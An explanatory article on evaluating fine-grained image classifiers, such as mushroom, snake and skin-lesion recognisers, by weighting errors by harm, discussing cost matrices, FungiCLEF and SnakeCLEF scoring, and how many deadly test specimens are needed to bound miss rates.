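# Weighting recognition errors by harm: how to evaluate fine-grained classifiers when a few rare confusions can kill

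## Why accuracy hides the errors that kill

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. In fine-grained recognition, many of the classes look alike, such as species within a genus, breeds of dog, or kinds of skin lesion. Developers train the classifier on thousands of labelled photographs, adjusting it until its answers mostly agree with the labels. They then run it on a test set of photographs not used in training and usually report its accuracy, the share of the test set it classifies correctly.

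Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. That is fine for most purposes, since a birdwatcher who gets a warbler wrong loses very little, but it is a problem when some of the classes can kill. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) gives the example of a blind person who asks a program whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If the program mistakes a destroying angel for a white button mushroom, the person may die. The opposite mistake means a missed meal, or "an empty basket", as *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) puts it. *FungiTastic* draws the same contrast for snakebite, where antivenom after a harmless bite may be unpleasant but leaving a venomous bite untreated is far worse. People already ask phone apps and chatbots such questions, and reports have linked some poisonings to the answers.

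### From photograph to answer

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) describes how most classifiers work in two stages. The first stage produces a score for every class, usually a probability. A mushroom classifier that covers 1,604 species therefore outputs 1,604 probabilities, which add up to 1. The second stage turns those scores into a decision, usually by naming the class with the highest score. This top answer is often all the user sees.

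Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.55 for the white button mushroom, 0.40 for the destroying angel, and 0.05 for everything else combined. If these probabilities are well calibrated, about two in five photographs like this one show a lethal species, but the top answer, "white button mushroom", leaves that out. The second stage doesn't have to choose the most probable class. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the best decision can be to act as if one class were true even when another is more probable. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. So a classifier can produce reasonable probabilities and still give an answer that is too dangerous for a forager to act on.

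### Rare species and lookalikes

The probabilities also have problems, one of which comes from how people collect photographs of living things. Some species are common and most are not, so a dataset that follows nature is long-tailed, meaning that a few classes have most of the examples and many have very few. *Danish Fungi 2020* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2021) uses 295,938 images of 1,604 species from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, to which volunteers submit their finds. The most common species, the bracket fungus *Trametes versicolor*, has 1,913 images and the rarest has 31. The dataset excludes species with 30 or fewer images, so these figures understate the tail. The later FungiTastic collection includes 2,427 species with fewer than five training observations each, where an observation is one specimen, sometimes photographed from several angles. Collectors add to the imbalance by favouring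 certain species and going back to the same places.

Accuracy falls when training examples are scarce. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) reports a simple baseline that names the right species 40% of the time when it has four training observations and 13% of the time when it has one.

In the training data for FungiCLEF 2024, that year's edition of an annual mushroom-recognition contest, poisonous species are rare as a group, with 49 of the 1,604 species and 12,977 of the 295,938 images. Yet the average poisonous species has about 265 images, against about 182 for the others. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), who placed third, argue in *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi* that the group's small share leaves a model too little material to learn the poisonous species well. The more worrying case is probably a deadly species with a few dozen photographs that looks like an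 edible one with a thousand. When a photograph leaves room for doubt, a program trained to be right as often as possible will lean towards the more common species.

Such pairs exist because a mushroom's appearance is a poor guide to its toxicity. According to *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024), many species look alike without being closely related, while a single species can vary considerably with age, season, light and soil. The genus *Amanita* includes the death cap and the destroying angel, and *Agaricus* includes the supermarket button mushroom. Both have a cap on a stem, and a young white specimen of one can pass for the other. Janouskova and colleagues note that some lookalikes can be told apart only by their DNA or by examining their spores under a microscope. Their examples are obscure *Psathyrella* species rather than well-known deadly ones, but more training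 will not help a classifier separate any two species if the photograph does not show the feature that distinguishes them.

### The two-by-two table

Judged by harm, the 1,604 species form two groups, dangerous and harmless. A system flags an item when it names a dangerous species, and otherwise lets the item through. Every test case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the item is dangerous and whether the system flags it.

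| | Flagged as dangerous | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous item** | caught | dangerous miss |
| **Harmless item** | false alarm | correctly passed |

A dangerous miss occurs when a dangerous item gets a harmless label, and a false alarm occurs when a harmless item gets a dangerous one. Some species errors are neither. If the system labels a death cap as a destroying angel, the case counts as caught, because both are deadly and the forager is still safe.

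Three shares follow from the table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of dangerous items that the system flags: caught, divided by the total of the top row.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless items that the system labels harmless: correctly passed, divided by the total of the bottom row.
- **Prevalence** is the share of dangerous items among everything the system sees: the total of the top row, divided by the total of both.

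The first two describe how the system behaves on each kind of item. Prevalence depends on what people show it.

Tan and colleagues count 60,832 images in the FungiCLEF 2024 validation data, which contestants use to check their systems during development. Of these, 2,532 show poisonous species, a prevalence of 4.2%. The organisers' overview lists a larger validation set of 91,231 images but doesn't give the number that show poisonous species. In this contest, "edible" means only that a species is not on the poisonous list, and is not a recommendation to eat it.

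Consider a "system" that ignores the photograph and always answers "edible".

| | Flagged as poisonous | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisonous** | 0 | 2,532 |
| **Edible** | 0 | 58,300 |

A classifier that labels every mushroom in the set edible is right 58,300 times out of 60,832, an accuracy of 95.8%. Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is zero because it misses every poisonous mushroom.

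Compare an imaginary system that really looks at the photographs, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It catches about 2,279 of the 2,532 poisonous images and raises 5,830 false alarms. Its accuracy is 90%, almost six points worse than the system that does nothing. The reason is plain once accuracy is written in terms of the three shares:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \text{specificity}$$

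When 4.2% of the mushrooms are poisonous, catching all of them instead of none raises accuracy by only 4.2 points. Raising specificity by one point improves accuracy as much as raising sensitivity by 23 points. A developer who tunes a system for accuracy on such data has very little reason to make it miss fewer poisonous mushrooms.

Mushroom classifiers have to name the species, not just judge edibility, so always answering "edible" would not work. But the poisonous images are still 4.2% of the set, so they can move species accuracy by at most 4.2 points. In the baseline experiments on FungiTastic, the most accurate model named the right species for 70.2% of the test images. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors were confusions between two harmless brown mushrooms and how many were death caps mistaken for edible species.

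People have long made this mistake. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental programme of tornado forecasts in 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts were useful, since they caught 28 of the 51 tornado cases. But they also raised 72 false alarms, and accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a caught tornado, so his score was lower than if he had never forecast a tornado.

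Learning algorithms can also end up ignoring rare classes without any human error. Elkan observes that the standard ones aim for accuracy. He describes C4.5, a popular program of the time that builds decision trees and then prunes them. When all classes but one were rare, it often pruned the tree to a single node that gave every case the common label. He calls this result useless wherever missing a rare class has serious consequences. The neural networks in today's mushroom contests do not ignore rare classes so completely, but training for accuracy also biases them toward common ones.

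### Accuracy as a choice of costs

The repair is to give each kind of error a price. Write *W*(true class, answer) for the cost of giving a certain answer when a certain class is the true one. A table of all these values is a cost matrix. The expected cost of a system on a test set of *N* cases is the mean of *W* over those cases:

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W(y_i, a_i)$$

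where $y_i$ is the true class of case *i* and $a_i$ is the system's answer. Lower is better. Now let *W* be 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one. The sum then simply counts errors, the expected cost is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus the expected cost. So accuracy is what remains of expected cost when every error costs 1.

With those costs, the always-"edible" system has an expected cost of 0.042 and the imaginary one 0.100. Suppose instead that a dangerous miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm. Counting each false alarm as 1, the first system's total cost is 2,532*r*, and the second's is 253*r* for its misses plus 5,830 for its false alarms. The totals are equal when *r* is about 2.6. Anyone who thinks that eating a poisonous mushroom is more than 2.6 times as bad as throwing away a good one, which seems hard to dispute, should therefore prefer the second system.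 The FungiCLEF organisers set the ratio at 100. Choosing by accuracy sets it at 1, which favours the first system.

Accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful. It looks neutral because nobody has to state how harmful each error is, which is difficult and often disputed. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the example of criminal sentencing, where a court that judged a prediction tool by its accuracy would be treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Few legal systems hold that view. Macro-averaged scores, which count rare species as much as common ones, don't help much, because a rare mushroom is not necessarily dangerous. Ferrer shows that averaging the error rate by class amounts to using another cost matrix, one that weights each error by the rarity of the true class.

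Accuracy is still the default. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for two-class classifiers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a fairness and accountability conference, accounting for more than half at each. Papers at CHIL, a health conference, favoured a measure of how well a system ranks cases.

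The ideas behind weighting errors by harm are not new. The rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost comes from statistical decision theory, and cost-sensitive learning brought it into machine learning. The philosopher C. S. Peirce answered Finley in 1884 with a formula for the average profit per forecast. The terms sensitivity and specificity come from the evaluation of clinical tests, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Value* traces them to Jacob Yerushalmy's work on the reading of chest X-rays. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) used decision theory to choose a test's cutoff according to its health or financial costs.

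An evaluator first needs to weight each possible confusion by the harm it would cause, because every later step depends on those weights. The next step is to assemble a test set with enough deadly specimens to reveal dangerous misses. Only after that does it make sense to choose the rule that turns probabilities into answers, score the resulting system, and compare it with rival models using the same weights. Apps and chatbots already in use also need checking, usually by outsiders who see only the answers. The decision to release or withhold a system has to wait until all of this is done.

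## Setting the cost of each error

A cost matrix for the 1,604 species of Danish mushrooms has about 2.6 million cells, too many to fill in one by one. Most of the cells repeat the same values, because a wrong name does harm only when someone acts on it. Setting the costs therefore starts with listing what people do with the classifier's answers.

A forager can eat the mushroom, throw it away or show it to someone who knows. A doctor treating a snakebite can give antivenom, and has to choose which one, or keep the patient under observation. A dermatologist can take a sample of a lesion, cut the whole thing out, or send the patient home. Write *C*(true class, action) for the cost of taking an action when a given class is the true one. The entry in the cost matrix is then

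$$W(y, a) = C(y, \text{the action that answer } a \text{ leads to})$$

so two answers that lead to the same action must cost the same, whatever the true class. "Death cap" and "destroying angel", for instance, both send the mushroom to the bin. With two actions and a few groups of species that do similar damage, the 2.6 million cells shrink to perhaps half a dozen numbers.

The formula assumes that people act on the classifier's answer, and some don't. If half of the people who read "edible" then check a good field guide and throw out the dangerous finds, a wrong "edible" does half as much harm, so its cost should be halved.

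### Two matrices in use

FungiCLEF sorts every species into one of two groups and assigns harm weights only to confusions between the groups. Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2023) set the weights in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, and the 2024 contest kept them.

| True species | Answer: a poisonous species | Answer: an edible species |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisonous** | 0 | 100 |
| **Edible** | 1 | 0 |

This fits the forager's choice between eating and discarding, but the 2024 contest used a slightly different matrix. The organisers ranked teams on the sum of this cost and the ordinary species error, which adds 1 for any wrong name. A poisonous mushroom labelled edible therefore counts as 101 and an edible one labelled poisonous counts as 2, a ratio of 50.5. Picek and colleagues designed the sum for a user who, reasonably, wants the right name as well as a safe meal. Anyone borrowing "the FungiCLEF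 weights" could therefore mean either set.

SnakeCLEF, the sister contest for snakes, covers 1,784 species and also penalizes confusions within each group. The penalty matrix comes from *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023* (Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues, 2023).

| True species | Right name | Wrong name, harmless species | Wrong name, venomous species |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Venomous** | 0 | 5 | 2 |

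Here a dangerous miss counts only 2.5 times as much as a false alarm. At that ratio, the system that called every mushroom edible would narrowly have beaten the one that looked at the photographs, since they broke even at about 2.6. The organisers chose the figures to illustrate that one error is worse than the other, and don't defend them as medically accurate. In practice, they add, the weights would depend on what happens after the recognition, including the potency of the venom, the price and side effects of the antivenom, and the state of the patient. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* (Picek, Hrúz and Durso, 2024) reused the matrix to compare the two years directly.

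### The universal antivenom

To keep the scoring simple, the SnakeCLEF organisers assume that one antivenom works against every venomous snake and does no serious harm to a person who didn't need it. They acknowledge in footnotes that neither assumption is true. Hundreds of antivenoms exist, each effective against only some species, and the right one is not always available. Needless treatment wastes a scarce drug and can cause anaphylaxis (a violent allergic reaction) or death, although patients are more often harmed by going untreated.

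SnakeCLEF's penalty matrix doesn't follow from its assumption that one antivenom works for every bite. If that were true, a doctor who mistook a krait for a cobra would give the same drug, and the patient would do just as well. The penalty for that confusion should then be 0, or 1 if a wrong name counts as an error in itself. SnakeCLEF sets it at 2, the same as for mistaking a harmless snake for a venomous one. A higher penalty makes sense only because there are in fact many antivenoms, but then no single figure can be right, because the harm depends on which antivenom the hospital has. Confusing two venomous species does no harm if that antivenom covers both, but may be as deadly as calling the snake harmless if it covers only one.

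India has more than 75 medically important venomous species, but Picek and colleagues note that almost all work on specific antivenoms has concentrated on four of them. The contest's Indian test covers those four and 39 others. If one of the 39 bites someone, there may be no effective drug even when the species is identified correctly.

People also make mistakes when writing a matrix down. The contest's task page, ImageCLEF's *SnakeCLEF 2023* (2023), says it will penalise mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one "but not the other way around", yet the formula just below gives a penalty of 2 for mistaking a harmless snake for a venomous one. Etheredge (2024), a FungiCLEF entrant, made a more serious mistake in *OpenWGAN-GP for Fine-Grained Open-Set Fungi Classification*. He first states the rule correctly, with a penalty of 100 for labelling a poisonous mushroom edible. But his training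 formula multiplies the penalty by 100 when the true species is *edible*, so the model learned above all to avoid false alarms. He still came second overall. "Confusing edible for poisonous" can mean either direction, and the simplest safeguard is to run one death cap through the code with the answer "edible" and check the penalty.

### What "unknown" should cost

About 30% of the observations in the FungiCLEF 2023 validation and public test sets show species absent from the training data. The right answer for these is "unknown", so "unknown" needs a row and a column in the matrix. The poison matrix counts "unknown" as edible, as Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer (2024) point out in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, their report on the winning 2024 entry.

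Under this scoring, a system that answers "unknown" to a photograph of a death cap gets a penalty of 100, the same as if it had answered "button mushroom", even though a sensible forager doesn't eat what the app can't identify. A system that gives an edible name to a species absent from its training data gets no penalty, though such species do poison people. Etheredge cites 1,303 reported mushroom poisonings in China in 2023, which investigators traced to 97 species, 12 of them newly discovered. A classifier trained a year earlier would probably have had no class for those 12.

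Wolf and colleagues adapted their system to the rule. It answers "unknown" when the entropy of its probabilities exceeds a limit. Entropy is 0 when one species has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They set the limit at 2.5 when the leading species was edible and at 7 when it was poisonous. With 1,604 species, entropy in its usual units cannot exceed about 7.4, so a poisonous guess hardly ever became "unknown". This was a sensible way to win, since the contest's penalty was 100 for each poisonous mushroom labelled "unknown". But the contest's rule gives a system no reason to change a doubtful "edible" to "unknown", because both answers carry the same penalty on every row.

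FungiCLEF 2023 had another track that priced "unknown" for a different user, a biologist looking for new or unrecorded species.

| True species | Right name | Wrong name | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Not in the training data** | – | 10 | 0 |

The penalty for a missed discovery is 10, while a false "unknown" gets a tenth of the penalty for an ordinary error, because an expert can look again. Answering "unknown" for a death cap therefore carries a penalty of 100 in one track and 0.1 in another track of the same contest. The lower penalty suits the biologist, but it is hard to think of anyone whom the higher one suits.

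The poison matrix has a further flaw in its single price for all poisons. A species that causes an evening of vomiting costs 100 and so does one that destroys the liver. Given a choice between a system that misses two of the first and a system that misses one of the second, the matrix favours the second system. A forager's matrix that repairs both faults might look like this, where *D* and *S* stand for prices still to be found:

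| True species | Answer: an edible species | Answer: a poisonous species or "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadly** | *D* | 0 |
| **Sickening** | *S* | 0 |
| **Edible** | 0 | 1 |
| **Not in the training data** | average of the rows above | average of the rows above |

The last row weights each average by how common the three kinds are among unseen species. If unseen species are poisonous as often as those in the training data (49 in 1,604), then even FungiCLEF's flat cost of 100 gives an average cost of about 3 for calling an unseen species edible. That is three times the cost of a false alarm, but the contest assigns no cost to this error.

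### Finding the numbers

Most published cost matrices are based on judgement. *CS-AF* (2020), which combines several skin-lesion classifiers into one, sets out principles for choosing the costs: all must be positive, and calling a melanoma a benign keratosis must cost much more than the reverse. It then tests the method on a second matrix that reverses the order of severity, making melanoma the least serious diagnosis. This makes sense as a test of the software, but it also shows that the software will optimise for any matrix it is given, without warning the user if the order of severity is medically wrong.

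Large differences between penalties can have little effect when the reward for a correct answer is also large. *GRPO++* (2025) trains a dermatology model with a reward of +10 for the right disease, −5 for calling melanoma dermatitis, −2 for confusing actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch) with seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), and −2.5 for any confusion not on its list. Compared with answering correctly, the model loses 15 points for the melanoma error and 12.5 for an unlisted one. The melanoma penalty is twice the unlisted penalty, but the ratio of these losses is only 1.2, close to the ratio of 1 under plain accuracy. Failing to name a valid disease also scores −5, so the model gains nothing by declining to answer instead of calling melanoma dermatitis.

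Experts asked to name a cost directly tend to give round numbers. It is easier for them to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. A dermatologist who would remove at most 30 harmless moles to avoid leaving one melanoma has set the cost ratio at 30, which determines the probability of melanoma at which to operate. Asking several such questions can reveal inconsistencies. Someone who would throw away 1,000 baskets of safe food to avoid a death, and 10 to avoid a night of vomiting, has implied that 100 nights of vomiting are as bad as one death. If that sounds wrong to them, one of the first two answers has to change. It also matters who answers, because a miss harms the forager, while the developer hears mostly about false alarms, from users annoyed that the app labels everything they pick as dangerous.

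Medical data can constrain some of these guesses. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. As an invented example, suppose a deadly species kills one in ten of the people who eat it, and each would have lived another 40 healthy years. The average loss per meal is then 4 healthy years. If a sickening species causes two days of illness, and each day of illness counts as a fifth of a healthy day lost, the loss per meal is 0.4 of a day. On these figures *D* should be about 3,650 times *S*. FungiCLEF sets them equal, and no plausible change to the figures would justify that.

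DALYs aren't enough to fill in the mushroom matrix, however, because throwing away a basket of edible mushrooms harms no one's health. Someone still has to decide how many lost dinners are as bad as a night of vomiting. Snakebite is easier because needless antivenom also injures people, so DALYs can measure both errors.

Raw death rates can also be misleading. India has 1.1 to 1.7 million snakebites a year and 40,000 to 60,000 deaths from them, according to the SnakeCLEF organisers' sources, so between 2% and 5.5% of bites are fatal. That average mixes dangerous snakes with harmless ones and treated patients with untreated ones. For each species, the matrix should instead use the death rate without antivenom minus the death rate with it, because that is the difference a correct identification makes. A snake whose bite usually killed despite treatment would have a high fatality rate but a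 fairly small cost of misidentification.

Errors can also be priced in money. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) prices seven kinds of skin lesion from US medical billing codes. A visit to the dermatologist costs \$75.15, and a lesion suspicious for melanoma adds a wide biopsy at an average of \$136.28, with further laboratory staining for up to half of the samples. Benign keratoses are priced at \$106.01, on the assumption that about one in ten follows the melanoma pathway, because some look so much like melanoma that doctors cut them out anyway. This method prices actions carefully, and anyone can check it. But billing codes cover only care that was provided, so they can't price the largest cost, that of leaving a melanoma untreated.

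### A reward table in training

In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* study, Catarina Barata of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and her colleagues tested whether an expert table makes a practical difference to skin-cancer diagnosis. Experts drew up tables of rewards and penalties that balanced the benefits of a correct diagnosis against the harms of each kind of error. The researchers applied the tables through reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward or penalty after each answer and adjusts itself to collect more reward. They compared this with ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce the labels.

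*Reinforced Learning Model Can Improve Sensitivity of Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Gotkine, 2023) reports that sensitivity for melanoma rose from 61.4% to 79.5% with the tables. The ordinary model missed about 39 of every 100 melanomas, and the new one missed about 20. The university's announcement, *DEEC professor's study puts artificial intelligence at the service of skin cancer* (Técnico), also reports a gain for basal cell carcinoma and a rise of twelve percentage points in the rate of correct diagnoses by dermatologists who used the method.

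The sensitivity figures show that a table of harms can greatly change which mistakes a model makes, but not that the experts chose the right penalties. A harsher penalty for a missed melanoma would probably have raised sensitivity further and sent more people with harmless moles to surgery. The dermatologists' improvement is more persuasive because it is measured in correct diagnoses, so it doesn't depend on whether one agrees with the table.

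### Related species, unrelated harms

The tree of life seems to offer a ready-made matrix that would make it unnecessary to ask experts. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measures the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor, the point in the tree where the branches leading to the true class and to the classifier's answer meet. Two species of one genus meet one step up, while a mushroom and a snake meet near the top. Well-known image classifiers had come to make far fewer mistakes over the years, but the remaining mistakes were about as severe by this measure as before.

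The paper's opening example is a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But WordNet, the hierarchy of English nouns used to organise the ImageNet photo collection, groups people and trees as organisms and puts lampposts among the artefacts. Person and tree therefore share a lower common ancestor in the hierarchy than lamppost and tree do, so confusing them counts as the milder mistake.

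The same problem occurs with mushrooms. To illustrate how alike species can look, the FungiCLEF 2024 overview shows the blusher, *Amanita rubescens*, beside the panther cap, *Amanita pantherina*. Many people eat the blusher after cooking it thoroughly, but the panther cap is poisonous. Because the two share a genus, mistaking the panther cap for the blusher gets the lowest severity of any error. Mistaking a death cap for a deadly webcap, which belongs to another family, counts as worse, although a forager would throw the mushroom away under either name. Picek and colleagues show a similar pair of snakes from the same family, the deadly boomslang of southern Africa and a harmless green snake that looks very like it.

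Training on such a measure could make matters worse. One of Bertinetto and colleagues' methods replaces the single correct label with "soft" labels that give partial credit to related classes. The credit for class *A* when the true class is *C* is proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\, d(A, C)}$$

where *d* is the height of the common ancestor divided by the height of the whole tree, and *β* controls how fast the credit falls off. In a tree of seven levels with *β* = 4, a value that later papers also test, a species of the same genus gets 56% as much credit as the true one. A photograph of a panther cap would then teach the model that "blusher" is more than half right.

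The average severity can also improve without any mistake becoming less severe, since it counts only the cases that a system gets wrong. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes with an average severity of 4, and then makes 100 more with a severity of 1. The average falls to 2.5. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found this in practice. As developers pushed models to respect the hierarchy, severe mistakes stayed about as common, and the models made many more mild ones. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reported the same pattern on tieredImageNet-H, where several rival methods had a lower average severity but many more mistakes at every level. Expected cost avoids the problem because it averages over all cases, including the correct ones at 0.

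Taxonomy is still useful for training a classifier. Wolf and colleagues trained their model to predict the genus as well as the species, and its cost on the poison matrix fell from 0.220 to 0.181 per observation. They think this worked because most genera contain only edible species, so a model that gets the genus right usually gets edibility right too. But relatedness shouldn't determine the cost of each error, because the fatal confusions are the cases where it is a poor guide to harm.

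### Are the weights arbitrary?

The contests give some support to the objection that all these numbers are made up. In 2023 two sets of organisers, with several members in common, set the cost ratio at 100 for mushrooms and 2.5 for snakes. Neither derived its figure from medical data. Giving someone antivenom they don't need is worse than throwing away edible mushrooms, so the ratio for snakes should perhaps be lower, but nobody has shown that it should be forty times lower.

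The objection doesn't justify going back to accuracy, though, because accuracy counts every error equally, and nobody defends a ratio of 1 for death caps. An evaluator who isn't sure whether the right ratio is 50 or 5,000 still knows that it is far above 1.

When the ratio is uncertain, the evaluator should use a range. The evaluator can put the exchange question to several people with different stakes, then calculate the expected cost at the lowest and highest answers. For two systems at fixed settings, the difference in expected cost is linear in the ratio, so a system with the lower cost at both ends has the lower cost throughout the range, and the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the order flips within the range, the choice depends on how bad people think a miss is, and the evaluator should publish the ratio at which it flips. The objection still applies to a single unexplained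 number, especially one that developers will train for.

### Refusing to trade

A deeper objection is that a death and a spoiled dinner don't belong on the same scale, whatever the weights. Under the FungiCLEF poison matrix, a system improves its score by missing one more poisonous mushroom if that spares 101 foragers a false alarm. Raising the penalty for a missed poisonous mushroom to a million would still allow this tradeoff, but it would take more than a million avoided false alarms to improve the score.

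If a missed death cap had infinite cost, the only acceptable program would call every mushroom poisonous, because any "edible" answer has some chance of being wrong. People already accept small risks of death, such as the risk of driving to the woods. But the objection to weighing deaths against discarded dinners is partly right, because a cost ratio ignores the fact that the person who dies is not the person who got to eat a safe mushroom instead of throwing it away.

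A fixed limit on dangerous misses partly answers the objection, because nobody has to put a price on a life. The evaluator sets the highest acceptable miss rate for deadly species, say 5 in 1,000, rejects every system above it, and picks the remaining system with the fewest false alarms. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. The limit can later serve as a condition of release.

Choosing a ceiling on misses still implies a judgment about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose that lowering the ceiling from 5 misses to 4 would add 500 false alarms. Anyone who leaves it at 5 is treating one miss as less harmful than 500 false alarms, even if they never state a ratio.

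With a ceiling alone, a system also gains nothing by missing fewer deadly mushrooms than the ceiling allows. Suppose two systems are tested on the same photographs, 1,000 of which show deadly species. The first misses 5 of the deadly mushrooms and raises 3,000 false alarms, and the second misses 1 and raises 3,010. Both pass, and the rule picks the first, which misses four more deadly mushrooms to avoid ten false alarms. It is better to use the ceiling to rule systems out and then choose among the rest by expected cost, with *D* and *S* still in the matrix.

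## Building a test set that can detect rare deadly errors

A ceiling of 5 misses per 1,000 deadly specimens is hard to enforce with a test set that contains only a dozen of them. A system that misses one death cap in 20, which is ten times the ceiling, will still identify all twelve correctly more than half the time. Public test sets are often large, but they consist of whatever volunteers happened to photograph, and any one deadly species is usually a tiny share of the photos.

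### What the public datasets contain

Most of the photographs come from websites where people post sightings of wild species and other users or experts confirm the names. The best known is iNaturalist. A 2017 dataset drawn from it has 5,089 classes and about 675,000 images, according to a comparison in Picek and colleagues' Danish Fungi 2020. But a big dataset can still include few of the relevant species, and a later iNaturalist edition had only 384 species of fungi.

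The snake contests also draw on iNaturalist. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2022*, by Picek, Hrúz and colleagues, describes a cap of 400 observations per species in any one country, meant to even out the numbers. The grass snake, *Natrix natrix*, still had 6,472 images, while the rarest species had 5.

| Dataset | Species | Images | Smallest class | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Fungi 2020 | 1,604 | 295,938 | 31 | 1,913 |
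| SnakeCLEF 2022 | 1,572 | 318,532 | 5 | 6,472 |
| SnakeCLEF 2023 and 2024 | 1,784 | 218,615 | 3 | 2,079 |

These counts include the training images, so the test sets have even fewer. Danish Fungi 2020 puts 90% of each species' images, rounded up, into training, so a species with 31 images has only three for testing. A classifier that misses a third of that species' specimens has a 30% chance of getting all three right. In SnakeCLEF 2022, the rarest species had two test images.

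FungiTastic has 2,829 species in its main training set and a separate subset for species with fewer than five training observations. The test part of that subset has 999 observations of 567 species, an average of fewer than two each. The 2025 mushroom contest concentrated on such species. According to the *FungiCLEF 2025 Benchmark* page, every class had one to four labelled examples, and the organisers ranked teams by top-5 accuracy. This measure gives full credit if the true species is among the system's first five guesses, even if that species is the death cap and the four guesses ahead of it are edible. The winner scored 78.9%.

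### Counting every species equally

The usual remedy for a long tail is macro-averaged F1. For each class *c*, recall $R_c$ is the share of that species' photographs that the system names correctly, and precision $P_c$ is the share of the photographs given that name that really show the species. F1 combines the two so that a low value of either pulls it down, and the macro average is the plain mean over all *C* classes:

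$$F_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}F_c$$

Under macro F1, a species with two test images counts as much as one with 900. The best FungiTastic baseline has an accuracy of 75.3% but a macro F1 of 44.5%. The gap is much smaller on Danish Fungi 2020 (80.5% and 74.3%), probably in large part because that dataset leaves out the rarest species. Using macro F1 instead of accuracy can also change a ranking. In SnakeCLEF 2022, the team that came third on macro F1 had a slightly higher accuracy than the team that came second.

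Evaluators learn more from a breakdown by class frequency than from either average. Picek and colleagues compared a model that used photographs with one that used written descriptions of them. They sorted the FungiTastic test images into ten bins by how common the species was, and both models did worst on the infrequent species. On a subset of six well-known genera, combining the models raised accuracy from 67.3% to 67.7% but lowered macro F1 from 40.5% to 39.8%. The gains were mainly on species with more than 100 samples, while the photograph model alone did better on the rare ones.

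None of this measures harm, because most rare species are harmless. The 49 poisonous species in the FungiCLEF 2024 training data account for 4.4% of the images but would determine only 3.1% of macro F1, so switching from accuracy to macro F1 gives them less weight. A system that recognised every edible species and never recognised a poisonous one would lose only a few points. Macro F1 also penalises mistaking a death cap for a destroying angel, although this does no harm because both are deadly.

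The contest's poison cost has a different weakness, which is that it counts each species in proportion to its number of observations. Etheredge notes that macro F1 is the only contest score that corrects for class imbalance. If 95% of the poisonous specimens belong to species that cause stomach upsets, a system can miss every death cap and still have a sensitivity of 95%. The evaluator therefore has to report sensitivity separately for each deadly species, along with the number of specimens.

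### How many deadly specimens are enough

Suppose a system has a true miss rate of *p* and the evaluator shows it *n* independent deadly specimens. The chance that it misses none of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

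If a classifier misses none of *n* test cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. This 3/*n* rule gives a bound of about 1% for 300 cases and about 0.1% for 3,000. The approximation is good for *n* above 30 or so. With no misses on the three test images of the rarest species in Danish Fungi 2020, the exact bound is 63%.

If the system does miss some, the 3 becomes a larger number.

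| Misses found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Specimens needed to support "below 1%" | Specimens needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |
| 4 | 9.2/*n* | 915 | 9,150 |

Testing only the minimum number of specimens is also a bad plan, because good systems will often fail. For a ceiling of 5 misses in 1,000, a system could pass by missing none of 600 specimens. But a system with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a fifth of the ceiling, misses at least one of the 600 about 45% of the time. With 2,000 specimens, the evaluator can allow up to four misses. The good system then passes about 95% of the time, and a system exactly at the ceiling passes about 3% of the time.

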